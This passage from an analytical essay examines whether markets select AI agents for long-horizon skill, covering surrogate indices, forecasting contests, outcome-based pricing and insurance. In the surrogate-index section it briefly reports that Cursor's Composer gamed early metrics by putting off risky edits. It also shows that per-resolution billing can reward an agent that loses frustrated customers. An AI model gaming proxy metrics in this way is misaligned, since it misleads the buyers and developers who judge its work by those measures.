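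People seem to split up ordinary work too. The Russian news site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October. The researchers still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Splitting a project of many years into parts that a computer can check explains how it can become feasible, but a business strategy doesn't divide into such parts.

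### Did buyers cause the rise?

Time horizons began to grow before there was much of a market. METR's series starts in 2019 with GPT-2, and OpenAI began selling access to its models only in 2020. Growth has been faster since 2024, and customer spending rose over the same years, so timing alone can't rule out the market as a cause of the acceleration.

Models with little commercial use provide a better test of the market's role. Claude Mythos Preview had the longest time horizon on METR's chart when METR published its result, although Anthropic had decided not to sell it to the general public. According to The Indian Express, the progress METR measured at Anthropic this autumn came largely from unreleased models whose training ended between July and October, so no customer had chosen them over a rival.

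However, these models probably inherited methods and data from versions that customers paid for, and their developer's revenue helped fund them. The test therefore shows that a model can acquire skill at long tasks before the market has selected it, but not that the skill would have appeared without a market.

Vercel's data on tool use show that demand grew after the skill appeared. Between October 2025 and April 2026, requests that ended in a tool call rose from 11.4% to 22.2% of all requests on Vercel's gateway, and from 31.6% to 58.9% of tokens. The sharpest rise came after January, by which time Opus 4.5 already had a time horizon of about five hours.

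Those shares imply that a tool-calling request used, on average, about 3.6 times as many tokens as one without tool calls in October and five times as many in April. Vercel's figure of 2.6 compares tool-calling requests with the average for all requests. The increase could mean that agents were taking on longer jobs or using more tokens for the same job. A chatbot that looks up the weather also calls a tool, so the figures are weak evidence of long work, and they don't show whether any of it succeeded.

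Switching is also too weak to have produced most of the rise. Suppose two rival models have equal market shares and horizons of 10 and 14 hours. If every customer moved to the better one, the average horizon would rise from 12 hours to 14, or 17%, and no difference would be left to select on. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the ten weeks between two Opus versions raise the horizon by about 56%. New versions are much better than the ones they replace, so nearly all of the rise is in the transmission term of the Price equation.

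Buyers can still influence what developers build. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task on the FrontierCode test at its high setting. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token, but at its maximum setting it cost $12.82 per task for nearly the same score. A customer who compares the cost of finished jobs has a reason to pay for the more capable model, and Anthropic has a reason to make the next one better at finishing jobs. These figures are Anthropic's own, and they cover jobs whose results arrive quickly.

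The market's most likely effect is on how much developers spend and what they train models to do. They would probably have spent much less on training coding agents if they hadn't expected companies to buy them. That spending was based on expected sales, so it doesn't depend on customers having already chosen the models that were best at long tasks.

### Developers as their own customers

Unlike a customer, an engineer at Anthropic or OpenAI who gets a bad result can tell a colleague who trains the next model, or turn the failure into a training task. The company also has records that customers lack, so it knows which model version wrote a piece of code and can see whether the code still works six months later.

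OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices. Over a month of 21 working days, that is about $50,000, roughly five times what the median firm in Ramp's top 1% spends per employee. iXBT reports that agents' working time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day.

METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising almost twice as fast as before, which is the best evidence that using models internally speeds up progress. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and that the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

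The acceleration has other possible explanations. Naam argues that much of it was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain a lot of it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but that doesn't rule out other inputs, such as more staff.

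Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from settling the dispute. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to get access, which makes critics doubt how well it can act as a check on the company.

Even if METR is right, its finding doesn't show that anyone learned from the models' failures. Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants, and an assistant that writes code faster would speed up research even if nobody recorded its mistakes. The speedup dates from October 2025, well over a year after horizons began to grow faster, so internal use can't have started that faster growth, although it may be sustaining it.

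The learning explanation predicts the fastest gains on the work developers do themselves, and coding has improved a lot. But OpenAI's agents still do badly at writing the code that serves its models, a job its own engineers care about. And scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly for ring designs and floor plans, which few AI engineers need. OpenAI also cautions, according to iXBT, that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so even the improvement on its own work is partly uncertain.

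### Months and years

A working week, the longest horizon in METR's results, is about 2% of a working year. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a working year in about 20 months, around the middle of 2028. Even then, METR would be measuring how long a task takes a person, which is different from how long the task's result takes to appear.

Time horizons have risen mostly on tasks whose results can be checked quickly, such as the Fermat proof, which took 15 years' worth of agents' working hours but which a computer could confirm almost immediately. An analyst might choose a factory site in two weeks, but the owners may need ten years to find out whether it was a good choice, and no training method can shorten that wait. A developer could simulate the ten years, but as Vending-Bench shows, a model can then do well or badly for reasons peculiar to the simulation.

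The direct evidence on results that take months is mostly anecdotal. In a testimonial Anthropic chose for the launch of Fable 5.2, Joe Haddad, an engineer at Vercel, said the model had helped his team finish projects in a few days, and get them approved, after weeks of work with other models. Franzen suggests that companies check such claims by measuring how long a change takes to pass review and how often someone has to redirect the agent. Both are worth measuring, and a team could do it within weeks, but neither would show whether the approved code is still easy to maintain a year later, by which time most teams will have moved to another model.

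## Can more deployments or pay by results make up for slow outcomes?

A team that has already switched models gains little from learning that its old model's code aged badly, but the developer could collect that information from every team that used the model. A popular version does millions of jobs, so even if one firm's results for the year depend mostly on luck, the average over ten thousand firms might show which model plans better.

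More deployments reduce the noise in outcome data, up to a limit. They don't shorten the wait, because ten thousand three-year projects that start today will all finish in three years. They also don't show whether the model caused the results.

### How much the copies add

Investors have long tried to separate skill from luck, often with the Sharpe ratio. The ratio is a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by its volatility (the standard deviation of those excess returns). A strategy that beats the safe investment by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a volatility of 10%, has a yearly ratio of 0.5.

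To check that the average isn't luck, an analyst counts how many standard errors it stands above zero. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the track record's length, so, as *Backtesting* sets out, the count after T years is

t = (yearly Sharpe ratio) × √T

At a ratio of 0.5, reaching two standard errors takes 16 years. Price Action Lab's *Track Record Length For Determining Fund Manager Skill* repeats an example from the finance professor Kenneth French, in which a manager who beats the market by 5% a year with 20% volatility needs 64 years.

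These figures are optimistic. After 16 years the count averages two, so a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 still falls short of two about half the time. It needs about 32 years to have an 80% chance of passing. The square-root rule also assumes that one period's return doesn't help predict the next. *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (Lo, 2002) showed that monthly ratios generally can't be converted to yearly ones by multiplying by √12.

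Now suppose 10,000 copies of one AI model each run such a strategy for a different client. If their results were independent, 14 hours would provide as much evidence as one copy provides in 16 years. But the copies have the same weights and tend to make the same bets. If ρ is the correlation between any two copies' results, the variance of the average of n copies is

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where σ² is the variance of one copy's results. With independent copies only σ²/n would remain, so n correlated copies are worth

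n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Statisticians call this the effective sample size. With 10,000 copies and a correlation of 0.1, it is 10,000 / 1,000.9, or about 10, and the 16-year wait falls to about 1.6 years.

| Correlation between copies | Effective sample, 100 copies | Effective sample, 10,000 copies | Wait with 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 14 hours |
| 0.01 | 50 | 99 | 2 months |
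| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 1.6 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 8 years |

The effective sample can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between copies' results. At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred copies already provide most of the possible benefit, and going from 10,000 to a million adds almost nothing. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI agents' long-run results. Models from rival developers share many of their errors, so copies of one model probably share more.

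Some of the correlation between clients' results does no harm when buyers compare two models. A recession hurts the clients of both, so its effect cancels out in the comparison. But correlation caused by one model's habits remains. If every copy of a model advises its client to keep little stock and a shortage follows, ten thousand clients' bad years amount to roughly one observation about that habit.

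More deployments help most with failures that are rare but immediately visible. If a disastrous failure happens once in 100,000 jobs, a developer's own tests would probably miss it, but customers running millions of jobs will notice it within days.

The 1.6-year estimate also depends on profits arriving continuously, as they do in trading. Running more copies of a system can't speed up a result that takes years to arrive, such as whether a factory site was a good choice.

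Deploying more copies of a model does not remove bias from its record. Suppose careful firms prefer one model, and their projects succeed 10 percentage points more often whichever model they use. That model's success rate will overstate its quality, and a larger sample will only make the biased estimate more precise. Randomly assigning models to firms would remove the bias, but firms choose their own suppliers.

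### Predicting the slow result from quick ones

Economists who study job training also wait years for their results. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to shorten the wait by predicting the late outcome from several early ones. Researchers fit a formula to older data that include both early and late outcomes, then apply it to the early outcomes of a new experiment. The estimated long-run effect is the difference between the average predictions for the treatment and control groups.

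For a job-training programme in California, employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect over nine years. Predicting the effect this way gave standard errors 35% smaller than measuring it directly, because the prediction leaves out later variation unrelated to the programme.

According to *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), the method rests on three assumptions. In the new experiment, who gets the treatment must be as good as random after accounting for known characteristics. The treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early ones. The relation between early and late outcomes must be the same in the old data and the new experiment.

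The last assumption is likely to fail for AI models. Suppose a company wants to know how often a model's code survives a year without a rewrite. In its records, 80% of projects with no bug reports in the first month survived, and 40% of the others did. Half of the old model's projects had no bug reports in the first month, so 60% of its projects survived. For a new model, 70% of projects have no bug reports in the first month, so the company would predict that 68% will survive.

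But if the new model's faults take longer to appear and only 65% of its clean projects survive, the true figure is 57.5%, and the model with the better prediction is actually the worse model. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a product change that raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention.

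The same paper explains how hidden causes lead to overestimates. Well-run firms may have both fewer early bugs and longer-lasting software, so a model that only reduces early bugs will help less than the records suggest. Training on the index would add to the overestimate, since a model can learn to improve the early outcomes without improving the late one, as Cursor's Composer did when it put off risky edits.

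The method can work well when the product changes little. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested it on discounts for newspaper subscribers. After the first month, the index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. Using early revenue alone to choose who got discounts did not detectably beat the newspaper's existing practice, probably because a discount lowers revenue at first whether or not it keeps the subscriber.

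Companies often use cruder estimates. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which draws on interviews with practitioners, notes that some call any estimate from short-run effects a surrogate index, even a single early metric multiplied by a conversion factor. Such a shortcut does not protect against the paradox.

### Replaying the past

A developer can also test a model on decisions whose results are already known. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes start-ups that give a bot a snapshot of old data, ask for a prediction, then change the bot's instructions and ask again, which wouldn't work with people because they can't forget the outcome.

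A forecasting bot tested on past questions may have access to the answers. Its training text may describe what happened, or a search tool may return a page that someone edited afterwards. *AI forecasting in 2026* treats published claims that AI beat top forecasters on past questions as inconclusive because many of the studies report such leaks.

The safest remedy is to use only events that happened after the model's training data ends. If a decision's outcome takes three years to appear, the training data must have ended at least three years ago, which rules out every current model.

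Repeated attempts on the same data also produce false winners. A lecture handout from Donoho (2020) warns that with five years of data, trying more than 45 independent strategies almost guarantees that one with no real merit will show a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1. Over five years, a worthless strategy's measured ratio has a standard error of 1/√5, or 0.45, and the luckiest of 45 is on average about 2.2 standard errors too high, which gives a ratio of about 1. The same arithmetic applies to the best of 27 chatbots on a leaderboard.

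Simulation avoids the leaks because a simulated year has no recorded outcome. Simulating the same year with different models also shows what each one caused. But selection would then reward whatever succeeds in the simulator. El and Zou's simulated customers chose sales pitches much as real people did, which is encouraging for single choices but is little evidence that a simulator would be accurate over a year of them.

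### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests avoid the question of who caused an outcome, because a forecast comes true or not regardless of who made it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's benchmark takes some questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and generates others from databases such as Yahoo Finance. A new system gets a preliminary rank after about ten days and joins the main ranking after 50 days.

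The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls this a frozen baseline. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute accepts this criticism and planned to collect new predictions in the autumn.

Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse on the benchmark's market questions than if they had repeated the market's price, which the benchmark gives them. None beat the price after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 could appear to beat it by chance. The superforecasters' median and the leading AI system, from Cassi AI, came close to the price but didn't beat it. An AI system that matches superforecasters on these questions may therefore do so partly by copying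 the same price.

AI has improved rapidly in forecasting contests on live questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* records that Metaculus's professional forecasters beat its bots in every quarter of the year to mid-2025, and by more at the end than at the start. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would pass its professionals by mid-2027. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. However, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls such wins closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests.

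Large profits can come from luck, which makes them a risky shortcut to the same judgment. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. At fair odds, a bettor has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of such a gain, but if a million people each tried, luck alone could produce about 18 of them. The gain is therefore weaker evidence of skill than its size suggests. Preseen also finished outside the top five in the Cup that September.

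Forecasting contests reward judgment about events a few weeks or months away. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions with known answers are skewed towards the shortest horizons. Skill at short horizons may carry over to longer ones, at least in people. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as well as ordinary forecasters judged those 60 days away.

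A good enough forecaster could grade another model's three-year plan on the day the model proposes it, without waiting for the outcome. This requires a conditional forecast, such as how much a firm would earn if it built a factory in a particular place. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the institute found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and experts think it still trails top superforecasters on them.

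Choosing a plan also requires knowing what effect it would have. Firms often hire consultants when they are in trouble, so a forecaster may correctly expect a firm that hires them to do badly, even if the consultants help.

### Paying by result

Buyers can also make the seller bear the risk of failure through outcome-based pricing, in which they pay only when the AI delivers a result defined in the contract. This pricing is most common in customer service, where results arrive within days.

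Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that its agent, Fin, resolves. Under the terms in Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more. When Fin runs on another company's helpdesk software, a conversation also counts as resolved after 24 hours of silence. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the charge.

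A customer who gives up in frustration and leaves also counts as resolved, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands over to a person. Charging per resolution can therefore reward the worse version of an agent. Suppose one version satisfies 55 customers in 100, loses 5 whose frustration goes undetected, and passes 40 to staff, so its seller bills for 60. Another satisfies 50, loses 15 and passes on 35, so its seller bills for 65 despite satisfying fewer customers.

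Other sellers draw the line elsewhere:

| Seller | What counts as a billable result | When |
|---|---|---|
| HubSpot | The customer doesn't escalate to a person | After 72 hours |
| Zendesk | The conversation goes quiet and an AI evaluation finds the answer relevant | After 72 hours |
| Pegasystems | The case closes | At closing |
| Sierra | A resolved conversation, a saved cancellation or an upsell, among others | Set privately in each contract |

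The rows come from Zendesk, TechTarget's *Customer service AI pricing just turned into the biggest shell game* and Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*. TechTarget complains that sellers define the outcomes they charge for, which makes their prices hard to compare. Zendesk announced in May 2026 that a separate AI model would verify every resolution it bills for. That should catch some empty answers, but Zendesk also runs the verifying model.

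Pay by results gives the seller a reason to improve. When Intercom set its price at $0.99 per resolution, it expected each one to cost it $1.21, according to *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). It could close that gap by resolving more of the conversations it attempted or by spending less on each attempt. A seller paid by the token earns the same from a failed attempt as from a successful one.

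Few sellers charge only by outcome. Mondaq's *Outcome-Based Software Pricing* found that 4 of 65 software companies do, all in customer service. With 53 of the others, the customer bears the risk that the product doesn't work. Rike and Buchanan cite a 2026 survey by the investment firm ICONIQ in which 23% of companies building AI products used outcome pricing, up from 18% six months earlier. That survey includes companies that combine outcome pricing with other charges, so both figures can be right.

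OpenAI has reportedly begun letting some major customers pay only when its AI completes tasks such as support conversations (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs*, 2026). This matters for selection because OpenAI loses revenue when a task fails and, since it also trains the model, can fix the failure.

Salesforce also negotiates contracts whose fees depend on how much its AI raises revenue or cuts costs. These measures are closer to what buyers want but easier to dispute. The payments company Stripe warns in its guidelines that a rise in sales might come from a marketing campaign or the season. Cognizant's *Outcome-based pricing* (2026), which advises telecom operators that sell AI services, recommends confirming each result in the operator's own business records, not the agent's report, and verifying that the AI contributed as the contract defines. Confirming the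 result is routine, although the seller keeps the records. Verifying the AI's contribution to a year of strategy requires knowing how the year would have gone otherwise, and buyers lack that comparison, which is also why they can't judge the year at all.

### Warranties and insurance

A fee paid only on success can reveal a model's quality before any results arrive. Suppose two developers offer to run a three-year project on these terms, and each needs an average of $100,000 per project. The developer whose model succeeds 60% of the time can charge about $167,000, while one whose model succeeds 50% of the time must charge $200,000. The better model has the lower fee from the start, so buyers would select for three-year reliability without having observed it.

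Pay by results works only if developers know their own success rates. For long projects they mostly don't, and an overconfident developer might offer the lower price by mistake. Developers usually sell their models "as is", with no promise about the results. The main exception is protection against copyright claims, which OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have offered business customers since 2023.

An insurer sees the losses of many customers and keeps the records after those customers have switched models. Suppose one model causes one insured loss per 1,000 client-years and another causes two. An insurer with 20,000 clients on each would expect about 20 claims a year from the first and 40 from the second. It could then charge more for the riskier model, even to clients who had never had a loss.

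Some of this insurance already exists. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for legal claims that arise when an AI tool underperforms. The cover pays only if the tool does worse than it did at the start of the policy, so it covers a decline in performance but not a poor choice of model.

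Copies of one model may fail in the same week for the same reason. This correlation shrinks the effective sample size and also makes the risk harder to insure, because insurance depends on losses that don't all arrive together. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from ordinary business policies.

### Which traits, and how late

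| Route | What it would reward | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling many copies' results | Avoiding rare failures that show at once | Days or weeks |
| Surrogate index | Early outcomes that predicted success for older models | About a month or more |
| Tests on past data, simulation | Skill on replayed or invented events | Hours or days |
| Forecasting contests | Accurate probabilities for events in the near future | 10 to 50 days |
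| Pay per resolution | Ending conversations cheaply without staff | Up to 3 days |
| Insurance | Avoiding failures that lead to claims | A year or more |

Anthropic releases a new Opus version about every ten weeks, so every route except insurance can produce a result while the version it concerns is still the newest. An insurance claim in a project's third year would concern a version about fifteen releases old, and would probably be weak evidence about the models the insurer is pricing by then.
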